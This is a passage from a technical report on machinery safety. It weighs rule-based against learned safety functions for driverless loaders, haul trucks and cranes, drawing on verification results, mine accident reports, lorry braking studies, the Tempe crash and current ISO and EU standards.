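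Making an image network easy to verify greatly reduces its accuracy. One group of problems used networks trained to be easy to verify, on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The standard-sized network classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and the program could prove for 66% of them that the answer was correct and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified 57% correctly, and the program could prove this for 35%. These figures are too low for protecting people, although person detection is a different task and might give better ones.

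Verification programs also contain errors. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished prototype gave 955. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the machine's computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to output proofs that can be checked separately. An assessor could then rely on a small checking program instead of the large one that found the proof.

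### Which requirements can become properties

An engineer can easily specify that a network must never command more than 15 km/h for any combination of sensor readings within their physical ranges. A network can meet this requirement, and the engineer can prove that it does. But a one-line rule that caps every command at 15 km/h gives the same guarantee, so the proof alone is no reason to use a network.

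Proofs are more useful when the right limit depends on several quantities. A small network could calculate the loader's permitted speed from its slope, boom height and load, perhaps more accurately than a coarse table. An engineer could try to prove that the result never exceeds the limit for the zone, and that a heavier load never raises the permitted speed. The 2026 competition included problems of this second kind for ACAS Xu, using a new file format that allows a property to compare two runs of the same network. Such proofs cannot establish that the specified limit keeps the loader from tipping over.

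"The network detects every person" has no such form. An engineer would have to write conditions on pixels that define the set of all images containing a person. Anyone who could do that would already have a rule-based person detector and not need the network. Burton explains that even the informal requirement to detect a pedestrian needs refinement. Developers have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or hidden a pedestrian can be before the system is no longer required to detect them, and how many consecutive misses it can tolerate. These decisions make the requirement testable, but they still describe people on a road rather than pixels.

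Researchers have therefore proved weaker statements. The 2026 competition included a much reduced version of the object detector YOLO, with images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that the network still finds the same object when the pixels change slightly. A proof for 72 such images would not cover any other image, or a person whom the network missed in the original image.

A more ambitious approach places a second network in front of the first. In one problem, based on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a property can cover a whole range of positions. A loader manufacturer might build a generator for images of people and prove that the detector finds the person in every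 image the generator can produce. But the proof would not cover images the generator cannot produce, and those may include a person lying in a rut if no training image showed anyone in that position.

### Simulation and monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Simulation can supply more test hours than any fleet could. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, complete 30 million simulated hours in about four months. If no failure occurs, the developers can claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for the conditions in the simulator. But if the real quarry has a kind of glare that the simulator lacks, and the glare makes the network miss someone once every 100,000 hours, the failure rate on site is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is a hundred times the claimed limit, and more simulated hours would not reveal the difference.

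Developers can compare the simulator with reality, but usually in far fewer trials than they run in simulation. Lorentz and colleagues' acrobatic loader, which learned entirely in simulation, succeeded in all 12 real attempts with its arm at 31 degrees. This is good evidence that the simulator captured the movement well, but it rules out only failure rates above 22% per attempt, with 95% confidence, so it is very weak evidence about rare failures. Simulation is therefore most convincing as a way to find failures, which developers can then reproduce on the real machine.

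Another approach is to assume that the network will be wrong about unfamiliar scenes and detect them during operation. An out-of-distribution monitor compares each input with the training data and rejects those that differ too much. For a network with four numerical inputs, part of this monitor can be a written rule that checks whether each number is within its training range. Such a rule could have prevented the acrobatic loader from starting with its arm at 34 degrees if the loader had measured that angle.

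Images have no such ranges, so the monitor is usually a statistical method or another learned component, which can also make errors. If it examines ten images a second and wrongly rejects 1% of familiar ones, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. To limit the loader to one unnecessary stop in an eight-hour shift, the monitor could wrongly reject only one image in 288,000. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce false stops but delay the response.

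The gain in safety depends on why the network misses people. If 60% of its misses involve unfamiliar images and the monitor catches 90% of these, it prevents 54% of all misses. A detector that missed 1 person in 1,000 would then miss about 1 in 2,200. This helps, but a safety function at PL d may need a 100-fold improvement or more. The remaining misses are mostly in scenes that look ordinary, which the monitor does not flag.

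Burton also lists reliable confidence scores among the properties that developers can require. When the network assigns a confidence of 0.8, it should be right about 80% of the time, which developers can check with a few hundred images. For a confidence of 0.99999, the same check would need about 300,000 independent images without an error, so checking high confidence scores has the same limit as counting failures.

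Some monitors avoid these problems because they measure the conditions rather than the network. A light sensor can stop the loader at dusk, and a written rule can slow it when the camera image loses contrast. These monitors only help with conditions that engineers already know are dangerous, but an assessor can review them like any other rule.

### What a safety case can add

No single method is enough to verify a person detector, so developers combine several in a safety case, also called an assurance case. Burton bases the argument on a chain of causes. For the loader, the chain might begin with a training set that contains few people in grey rainwear. The network therefore responds weakly to grey figures in front of grey rock. On a rainy day it misses a surveyor. A later processing step should bridge short gaps in detection, but it stops doing so after half a second. Developers can intervene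 at each link, and each link needs its own evidence. They can count the images of rainwear, test the network on grey clothing and measure the longest gap the later step can bridge.

This is better than a single failure rate because it gives a reason to expect the rate to hold under conditions the tests barely covered. Burton considers direct measurement alone insufficient in most cases, since it cannot cover the input space and failures are not spread evenly across that space.

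The argument still has to be inductive, inferring general behaviour from limited evidence. Burton points out that most safety assurance works this way, which supports the complaint about a double standard. A safety case for a written program also relies on judging that its reviewers were competent and thorough. But the detector requires more judgement than the stopping rule. For the stopping rule, the assessor can see the complete logic and has to judge only whether its assumptions fit the quarry. For the detector, the assessor also has to judge whether thousands of images adequately represent everyone who may enter the quarry.

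A safety case can also fail. Burton expects that many applications will have a convincing argument only if developers narrow the system's operating conditions or accept more downtime. In a quarry, the manufacturer might allow driverless operation only in daylight, below 10 km/h and with compulsory high-visibility clothing. A safety case that leads developers to such restrictions is useful, even though it produces no new data about the network.

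### Evidence that would settle the question

A manufacturer can obtain the evidence a safety function needs for a small network with a few numerical inputs. The evidence would have to include a proof that covers the whole permitted range of inputs, a separate program that checks the proof, and measurements showing that the specified limits suit the real machine. An assessor would then have little technical reason to reject the component merely because it was trained.

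If a camera network is solely responsible for detecting people and encounters a person once every ten hours, a claim of PL d requires about 300,000 varied encounters without a miss. The network must stay unchanged throughout these encounters, and a second sensor is needed to reveal any misses. A good average would not be enough if the network often missed children or people lying down.

The network needs much less testing if it works alongside a laser scanner and either can stop the loader. Suppose measurements at the site show that the scanner misses 1 person in 100. The pair then meets the same target if the network misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of the people the scanner misses, and 3,000 encounters without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. Every encounter would have to involve someone the scanner misses, such as a person lying flat or crouching in a hollow. A test team with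 realistic dummies could stage one every five minutes and finish in 250 hours, then repeat the series after each retraining.

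## What accidents, field data and tests show

Few machines with learned safety functions have been in use long enough to produce counts like these, so most of the field evidence concerns conventional protections. The largest studies cover heavy lorries that have human drivers but brake automatically when they are about to overturn or hit something. For driverless machines, the best evidence is a series of accident reports from Australian mines.

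### Stability control on lorries

Roll stability control slows a lorry that is cornering fast enough to tip over. Electronic stability control (ESC) does this and also brakes individual wheels to turn a skidding lorry back on course. Manufacturers have sold roll stability control for US tractor units since 2003 and ESC since 2005.

The University of Michigan estimated that fitting roll stability control to every five-axle tractor-trailer in the United States would prevent 3,489 crashes, 4,384 injuries and 106 deaths a year, according to the trade magazine FleetOwner. The university did the work under an agreement between the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and Meritor Wabco, which sells such systems.

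These numbers are projections. *Analysis of Stability Control Systems for Tractor Semitrailers* describes how researchers searched national databases for crashes the system might have prevented, then estimated how many it would have prevented using simulations with real control hardware, field tests, expert opinion and fleet records. They had no representative crash data that identified lorries with the system.

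The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, used carriers' crash records instead. The institute found that roll stability control prevented more rollovers and jackknifes than electronic stability control (ESC), according to FleetOwner's *ATRI study contradicts NHTSA findings on ESC* (2012). This is odd because ESC includes the functions of roll stability control. Carriers may have bought ESC for their more dangerous routes, which would make it look less effective than it is.

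NHTSA nevertheless chose ESC, and its 2015 rule, *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles*, requires it on truck tractors and certain large buses above 11,793 kg. The rule makes the benefit of ESC harder to measure because few new tractors without it remain for comparison.

### Emergency braking on lorries

Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an imminent collision. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) also applies the brakes if the driver does not react. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems* (Teoh, 2021) studied both on the heaviest class of US lorries, using video and mileage data from motorways and similar roads between 2017 and 2019. The data covered 62 carriers and, according to AutoVision News, about 2,000 crashes in two billion miles.

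IIHS, the insurer-funded institute where Teoh works, gives the reductions for all crashes in *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020). The rear-end figures come from a statement that IST, a truck-safety group, made about the study.

| Equipment | All crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | 22% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Automatic emergency braking | 12% fewer | 41% fewer |

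A reduction of about two-fifths in rear-end crashes is large, but the study was not a controlled trial. The carriers chose their own equipment, and those that bought it may also have had newer lorries or better-trained drivers.

The figures suggest such a difference. If 30% of crashes involving unequipped lorries are rear-end crashes, then the lorries with AEB had about as many other crashes as the unequipped ones, as expected from a system that only looks ahead. But the lorries with warning alone must have had about 13% fewer other crashes, which a forward warning can hardly explain. Assuming a different share of rear-end crashes changes the 13%, but no share makes the two equipped groups equal in other crashes. Either the carriers differed or chance played a part, so the study cannot show that a warning works better than automatic braking.

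Emergency braking also depends on what the sensors recognise. Front crash prevention on cars reduced rear-end crashes with other cars by 53%, but with lorries by only 38% and with motorcycles by 41%, according to a study of more than 160,000 crashes reported in IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023). The command to brake is equally simple in all three cases, so the difference probably lies in detection, where a learned classifier might help.

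### Braking for obstacles that are not there

In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner Cascadia lorries after 18 complaints that the lorries had braked with no obstacle ahead. The braking ranged from a brief touch to a complete stop in the traffic lane. Trucking Dive reported that NHTSA's test centre included a steel plate over a trench among its scenarios, and that drivers described false braking near bridges and overhead signs. Large steel objects reflect radar strongly, so a radar can easily mistake one for a stationary vehicle.

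NHTSA upgraded the investigation in October 2025. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star lorries and 347 reports, of which 24 involve a crash and 13 an alleged injury. These figures need some care because the document lists one report with a fatality but zero deaths, and gives the manufacturer's share of the reports as 345 in a table and 315 in the text.

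Daimler Truck, the manufacturer, says the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the lorry by five miles per hour. A car following 30 metres behind would take about 13 seconds to close the gap at that speed difference, so most false activations would be fairly harmless. A full stop on a motorway is much more dangerous, and that danger does not show up in averages.

The investigation covers four braking systems. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while Wabco's OnGuard had a significantly lower claim rate on the same lorry models. False braking therefore depends partly on the system's design.

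NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler dated 27 April, shows that the investigation was still open at that date. NHTSA has not concluded that the lorries are defective. It asked Daimler for, among other things, the permitted rate of false alarms, the conditions that start and end braking, the effect of interference from other radars, and a curve showing the false alarms allowed at each level of detection.

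In these cases, the braking rule appears to have received bad data. If a sensor reports a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead, braking is the right response. A network that recognises bridges and signs could prevent some false stops, but it could also misclassify a real obstacle as a sign.

NHTSA's documents do not specify whether any of the four systems recognises objects with a trained network, but Tesla's driver assistance uses one. Newsday reported in 2023 that more than 750 Tesla owners had complained of false braking, while a separate investigation of 1.7 million Hondas had started with 278 complaints. The Tesla complaints show that learned perception has not eliminated false braking, but the totals do not show which technology brakes falsely more often, because complaints also depend on publicity and on how many cars are on the road.

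Emergency braking on lorries still appears to prevent more crashes than it causes. Teoh's data contain about one crash per million miles. If each of the 250,000 lorries drove 50,000 motorway miles a year, they would have about 12,500 crashes a year, and a 12% reduction would prevent 1,500 of those. Even if only one false-braking crash in 50 led to a report, the 24 reports would represent 1,200 crashes over several years.

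### Manned vehicles in the path of driverless trucks

In mines that use driverless haul trucks, a central control system assigns each truck a route and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it. The truck brakes when something enters that stretch. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, analysed 53 public summaries of incidents with such trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. None of the summaries they quote attributes an accident to a trained component.

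The most common type, with 18 incidents, was a manned vehicle entering the truck's reserved path, and seven of these ended in a collision. One of these collisions happened on a night shift in August 2014. The control room told a truck to turn right and drive a loop to reach an excavator while a manned water cart was approaching from the opposite direction. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* found that the intersection and the loop existed in the control system but nobody had marked them on the ground. The truck detected the cart but could not stop in time from about 40 km/h. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

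With the loader's half-second delay and braking of 3 m/s², a vehicle at 40 km/h needs 26 metres to stop. If the cart was approaching at the same speed, it would cover 47 metres in that time. The truck would then have had to recognise the conflict from 73 metres away, when the cart's driver still believed the road was clear.

The obstacle stop worked, but too late. The control system lacked an earlier rule to keep it from using an intersection until someone had marked it on site. A learned component that predicts other vehicles' movements might have detected the conflict sooner. A written rule could also have made the truck wait while any manned vehicle was within 100 metres, provided the cart transmitted its position.

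Mines give drivers a screen that shows where the driverless trucks are going, but the screens have contributed to incidents. In December 2014, a driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats when his vehicle's safety boundary crossed a truck's lane. The truck made an emergency stop, and the two vehicles came to rest about 4 metres apart. In 2016, a water-cart operator saw a truck on the screen and decided there was enough room. The truck braked, its wheels locked and it hit the cart.

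In another incident, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a truck that had just braked for it. The light vehicle's driver neither stopped nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that he trusted the truck to stop, and note that the same behaviour on a slippery road could plausibly kill someone. Drivers may trust a more reliable detector even more, so better detection would not solve this by itself.

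### Wet roads

Ten of the 53 incidents involved a loss of grip on a wet road. In July 2017, an empty truck was driving at 47 km/h down a curved 7-degree ramp when its rear wheels began to slide. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its programmed path, braked hard and slid into the roadside bank. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. A water truck had apparently put too much water on the ramp.

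A slope makes the loss of grip much worse than on level ground. The deceleration available downhill is

a = μ·g·cos θ − g·sin θ

where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is 9.81 m/s² and θ is the slope. With a μ of 0.4, the truck could brake at 2.7 m/s² and stop from 47 km/h in 32 metres. With a μ of 0.2, it could brake at only 0.75 m/s² and would need 113 metres. Halving the grip makes the braking distance three and a half times as long, where on the level it would only double.

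In March 2019, an empty truck lost its grip in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine and slid into the path of a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h, and nobody was in either. According to the regulator's statement in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, BHP had not applied a speed restriction because the weather changed so suddenly. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place. Mining Technology reports that the state's code of practice contained only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather.

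In the first case the stopping rule was wrong for the surface, and in the second nobody switched on the existing speed restriction. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues add that emergency braking may not be the best response once a truck is already sliding. A truck with locked wheels cannot steer, so a rule that requires full braking whenever the truck leaves its lane can prevent it from steering back.

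A learned component could estimate grip from wheel movements, weather and camera images, and slow the truck before it reaches the ramp. Much of this is possible without learning. Lorries already use written rules to brake individual wheels in a skid, and a mine could automatically lower the speed limit when a rain gauge registers a shower or a water truck has just passed. The control room often depends on people in the pit to report the state of the road.

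### Stopped trucks that start again

One of the most alarming incidents began with a loss-of-signal stop, which is among the simplest safety functions. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage for a mine failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two operators to drive them away manually.

According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, the operators did not know that their trucks were still connected. The trucks had stopped because the control system kept a protective zone around each nearby vehicle that had lost its connection. Staff deactivated those vehicles one after another. When they deactivated the last one, its zone disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off to resume their previous task. One operator was climbing aboard and took control from the cab. The other got out of the way.

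The rules all worked as written, but the restart rule was wrong because it released the trucks as soon as the original reason for stopping had gone, even if someone had approached in the meantime. A stopped truck was safe for traffic on the road but not for someone on the ladder. People could also switch off a critical protection by deactivating the vehicles.

One contributory cause was that the trucks "did not detect a person about to board". A learned person detector could have filled this gap, but so could a switch at the foot of the ladder that keeps the truck stationary until the operator resets it. The switch's failures would be much easier to list. WorkSafe Western Australia asked mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also told mines to assess the risk of letting staff override safety controls, and to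 consider moving stranded trucks by remote control.

Restarts caused problems elsewhere too. In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. According to a press report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, after the connection returned, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it. It stayed where it was at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. The company denied any failure of the autonomous system, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think some kind of communication error occurred. After a driverless truck hit an excavator at Goonyella in Queensland, the inspectorate found no defect in the equipment. It advised mines to review how they start up after communication outages, Australia's Mining Monthly reported.

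Four further incidents show how varied the causes are. Three are from the Western Australian summaries, and the fourth is from *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

| Incident | What happened to the protection | Could a learned component have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless drill entered an area where people were working (May 2018) | Bad data: the boundary in the control system was incorrect | Possibly, by recognising the manned drill ahead |
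| A worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it into the path of a driverless one (October 2018) | Missing data: the truck was not yet transmitting its position | Little, because the other truck had no room to stop |
| A driverless drill hit a parked light vehicle (October 2018) | Unknown: the public summary does not explain why detection failed | Unknown |
| A semi-autonomous dozer hit an excavator and trapped its driver, who was unhurt (New South Wales, May 2019) | Apparently absent: a procedure was meant to keep manned machines out of the dozer's lane | Yes, but a rule using both machines' positions could also have stopped the dozer |

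### The Tempe crash

The mine accidents mostly involve written rules without learned perception, but the best-documented fatal accident with an automated vehicle involved both. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

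The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. At its speed of about 70 km/h, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance. But the software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing.

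Uber's automated driving system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a written rule delayed its response for a further second. Uber had introduced the delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

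The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, to prevent the two from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated the accident with its system active, using 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the car avoided her in 17.

In this crash, the perception system supplied bad data, the software had no rule for people outside crossings, the delay rule was wrong, and an independent protection was switched off. A better network might have classified the woman correctly, but the protection most likely to have saved her was the one switched off, which did not depend on Uber's perception system. The crash is strong evidence for an independent layer of protection, but weaker evidence for rule-based logic itself, since one of the written rules made the outcome worse.

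### How much safer driverless trucks are

Accident reports do not show how often automation prevents accidents. Mining companies report large improvements, but the figures vary widely.

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) compared driven and driverless trucks at one Western Australian mine. AMSJ quotes a BHP executive on Jimblebar. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report the other two figures.

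| Comparison | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| All truck incidents at Jimblebar over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived | More than 90% fewer |
| Collision incidents at Jimblebar against BHP's mines without driverless trucks | 75% fewer |
| Near-collisions at Rio Tinto's driverless and driven sites | About 90% fewer |
| Incidents per million hours at one mine, financial years 2014 to 2018 | 866 with driverless trucks, 968 with driven ones: 11% fewer |

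Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the paper by Pascoe and colleagues for the 90% figure, although its abstract reports a difference of only 11%. Both figures could be right if incidents with driven trucks also fell sharply over the period. In that case, automation was not the only reason for the improvement.

Even the 11% gap is uncertain, because Pascoe and colleagues recorded only 998 incidents. Chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of this size even if the incidents were split equally between the two types of truck, which would make the comparison most precise. The most frequent hazard did change, from lack of driver awareness with driven trucks to the condition of the road with driverless ones.

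A mine that introduces driverless trucks usually also restricts access, retrains its staff and changes its traffic rules. These measures probably prevent some accidents by themselves. The comparisons are also between automated trucks and human drivers, so they cannot show whether learned control is safer than rule-based control.

### Rule-based and learned driving compared

Researchers can use simulation to directly compare different planners, the programs that choose a vehicle's path and speed, in the same traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) did this in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, using nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving with a simulator.

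One rule-based planner follows the centre of the lane. It generates 15 candidate paths with different speeds and sideways offsets, simulates each for a few seconds, and drives the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. In closed-loop tests, where the planner's decisions affect what happens next, it scored about 92 out of 100, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored just over 70.

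But in open-loop tests, which measure how closely a planner predicts what the human driver did, the learned planners did well and the rule-based one did poorly. A network can imitate each moment of a recording closely and still drive badly, because small errors take it into situations that were not in its training data.

Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) reported the first planner based on imitation learning to beat the 2023 rule-based planner in closed-loop tests, although its best version used written rules to check and score the network's proposals. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning with a simple reward. That planner scored 91.3 in traffic that replayed recordings and 90.6 in traffic that reacted to the car, about level with the rule-based planner.

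In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) added unusual events, such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, to the nuPlan driving benchmark and found that neither rule-based nor learned planners handled them safely.

These results concern driving and provide little evidence about safety functions. The simulator gives every planner the correct positions of all road users, so it does not test detection, which matters most for an obstacle stop. Its score also combines safety with comfort and progress, and a planner that scores 92 points still fails far more often than a performance level allows.

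Direct comparisons on heavy machines are rarer and smaller. In Lorentz and colleagues' tests with the acrobatic loader, the learned and conventional controllers each had strengths, but no one relied on either for protection.

### Small fleets and incomplete records

*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) reports that there were 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The number has grown quickly since. Komatsu alone has now commissioned 1,000, according to *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck* in Canadian Mining Journal. EACON claims more than 2,500 automated trucks and 120 million kilometres in a company announcement, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026), but gives no accident rate.

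Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident data internationally and found detailed descriptions only in Australia. The lack of published incidents elsewhere may reflect safe machines or just a lack of reporting to the public. Even the Australian public record is sparse. Summaries for all of Western Australia contain 53 incidents with driverless trucks in over eleven years, while the single mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied recorded 998 incidents with driven and driverless trucks combined. The public record also includes a lightning strike on a driverless truck that would have endangered a driver.

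The available figures use different denominators. Teoh counts crashes per mile, Pascoe and colleagues count incidents per hour, and NHTSA counts reports without a distance. At an assumed average of 30 km/h, the driverless trucks at Pascoe's mine had about 29 incidents per million kilometres, against 0.6 crashes per million kilometres for Teoh's lorries. The mine records many events that would not count as crashes on a motorway, so this difference does not mean that haul trucks are nearly 50 times as dangerous as lorries. To compare a learned obstacle stop with a rule-based one, operators would have to record how often a person came within the stopping distance and how often the machine failed to react. None of these sources contains either number.

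## Which functions should stay rule-based, one by one

Without such counts, nobody can rank learned and rule-based protection by the injuries they prevent. Engineers can still judge each safety function by the task it has to perform. Four questions help:

1. Can engineers write down the correct behaviour completely? They can for an emergency stop, because pressing the button must always cut the drive and apply the brakes. They cannot for recognising people.
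2. Can a sensor measure the triggering quantity without classifying a scene? Speed, tilt and oil pressure are plain measurements. Deciding whether the shape ahead is a person or a boulder is a classification.
3. Is there a simple action that always reaches a safe state? A loader can usually brake to a standstill, but a lorry on a motorway cannot.
4. Would learning improve the outcome enough to matter? No network can compare a speed with a limit better than a written rule does.

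A function should be rule-based throughout if engineers can specify it, a sensor can measure its trigger, a simple action is always safe, and learning would add little. In other cases, engineers should check these conditions separately for sensing, deciding and acting, because often only one part causes the difficulty.

If no single action is always safe, engineers first need a written order of preference among several actions. That alone is not a reason to use a neural network. A large benefit can justify the work of proving that a learned component is dependable, but it is not evidence that the component is dependable.

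### The machine standards in October 2026

The general standards grade how dependable a safety function must be, but the list of functions a machine needs comes mainly from the standard for its type. For haul trucks and loaders, that standard is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. Its scope includes only the additional hazards of autonomous operation. Other standards, such as ISO 20474, cover ordinary machine safety, and ISO 15817 covers remote control.

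Driverless farm machinery comes under ISO 18497. *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) is the first of four parts that replace the single 2018 standard, and Part 2 covers obstacle protection. In the final draft of Part 1, ISO describes the series as general principles from which committees can develop standards for particular machines. The draft excludes forestry and public roads, so it does not cover a driverless tractor while it crosses a public road between two fields.

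ISO 3691-4, whose current edition is ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), applies to driverless trucks in factories and warehouses. A loader manufacturer cannot claim compliance with it but can borrow from it, because its requirements are unusually concrete. *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, mentions brakes that engage when the power fails, a stop when the truck exceeds its rated speed, and a load that stays in place even during an emergency stop.

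For mobile cranes, the edition in force is still EN 13000 from 2010, with a 2014 amendment. DIN's *Cranes* (2025), a project entry from the German standards body, lists a draft successor from late 2025. The 2014 amendment shows that rule-based functions are not always easy to implement. According to CEN's *Cranes* (2013), the amendment's final draft, a group of crane manufacturers, component suppliers and safety organisations determined that the control system needed PL c. It found that no components on the market could achieve this, mainly because a crane has to process so many signals at once. The draft therefore kept the requirements of EN 954, the predecessor of ISO 13849.

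The new draft apparently ends this exception. Its contents list (DIN, *Krane*, 2025) includes a table of required performance levels under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849 and a diagram of a software development process. A network that estimates the load would be another signal source to justify.

A manufacturer's reference to a current standard is, by itself, limited evidence that a machine is safe. Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS warns in his article for KAN that some driverless machines reach the market labelled as compliant before their developers have fully ensured their safety.

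### The functions and the recommended logic

The recommendations below come from applying the four questions to a machine with a frozen model. In the third column, "learned" means learned within rule-based limits.

| Function | Part of the chain at issue | Recommended logic | Reason | Who would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency and remote stop | All three | Rule-based | One input leads to one action | Agility Robotics in part, since it wants robots that do not need a restart |
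| Stop on lost communication | Deciding | Rule-based | A clock measures the trigger | Operators who want machines to drive on through gaps in coverage |
| Brake application and steering integrity | Acting | Rule-based | It has to work when the computer does not | Hardly anyone |
| Speed limits and site boundaries | Deciding | Rule-based; a learned component may only tighten them | The function compares measured numbers with fixed ones | Supporters of end-to-end driving, who consider written rules brittle |
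| Load-moment and tip-over protection | Sensing | Rule-based; a learned estimate may only make the limit stricter | Sensors can measure load and posture | Manufacturers who want to lift more with a better estimate |
| Hydraulic and start-up interlocks | Sensing | Rule-based | Switches and valves suffice | Staff who override interlocks to save time |
| Wheel-slip and stability control | Deciding | Rule-based; a learned component may adjust it within tested bounds | Conventional versions already work on lorries | Researchers who find learned controllers better at the limits of grip |
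| Obstacle stop by measured distance | Deciding | Rule-based | The rule is short and the sensor's limits are known | Kurzidem and colleagues, who find conventional measures too restrictive |
| Recognition of people | Sensing | Learned, in addition to the measured stop | Nobody can write the specification | Supporters of a strict ban; Invanta, whose learned sensor can stop a machine |
| Choice of a fallback manoeuvre | Deciding | Rule-based order of preference | The choice ranks one hazard above another | Mehmood and colleagues, who accept an unproven backup if a check surrounds it |
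| Route planning and digging | Deciding | Learned | Rules are hard to write and the benefit is large | DGUV, which wants PL d for all motion planning |

### Stops, brakes and interlocks

ISO 13850 is the general standard for emergency stops on machinery. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets legal requirements that are almost as precise as a program. The stop must be available in every operating mode. After someone presses the button, the command must remain in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and the release may only permit a restart, not cause one. The device must also stop the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements if necessary. On a crane, engineers have to choose those movements in advance, but they can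 write them as rules.

A remote stop depends on radio, so the machine also has to stop when the radio fails. The same Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop by itself if it detects no validation signal "within a specified time", which the manufacturer has to choose. The table is based on a loader that is sent ten messages a second, each with an independent 10% chance of getting lost.

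| Time limit | Messages lost in a row | Distance at 20 km/h before the timer reacts | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 3 | 1.7 m | 32 an hour |
| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 2.8 m | 1 every 3 hours |
| 1 second | 10 | 5.6 m | 1 in 35 years of operation |

The last figure is far too optimistic because messages in a real quarry get lost in clusters, for instance when the loader drives behind a rock face. But the manufacturer can measure the gaps in coverage and adjust one number. A neural network might predict where the signal will fail, and it belongs in the route planner, which can then avoid those places.

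Restarting needs as much care as stopping. In automatic mode, a machine may restart without human intervention only if doing so does not create a hazard. The restart rule lacked such a condition at the Australian mine where two driverless trucks set off while their operators were boarding. An engineer could require that, after a radio fault, a truck restart by itself only if no ladder switch or access gate has opened since it stopped. A learned person detector may block the restart if it detects someone nearby, but its failure to detect anyone should not count as permission to restart.

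Brakes and steering have to work even if the software fails. According to ANSI, ISO 3691-4 requires the brakes to engage automatically when a truck loses control of its speed or steering. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a failure in the steering system of an autonomous mobile machine must not affect its safety, and a machine with power-assisted steering must stay steerable for as long as it takes to stop. From 20 km/h, the loader needs 2.4 seconds to stop on dry ground and 4.2 seconds where its brakes can slow it at only 1.5 m/s², so the hydraulic pressure reserve for its steering has to last more than four seconds.

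A written rule can also compare the commanded steering angle with the measured one and brake the machine when they differ for too long. A learned model may detect a slow deterioration earlier and request maintenance, but it should not be able to clear a fault that the rule has detected.

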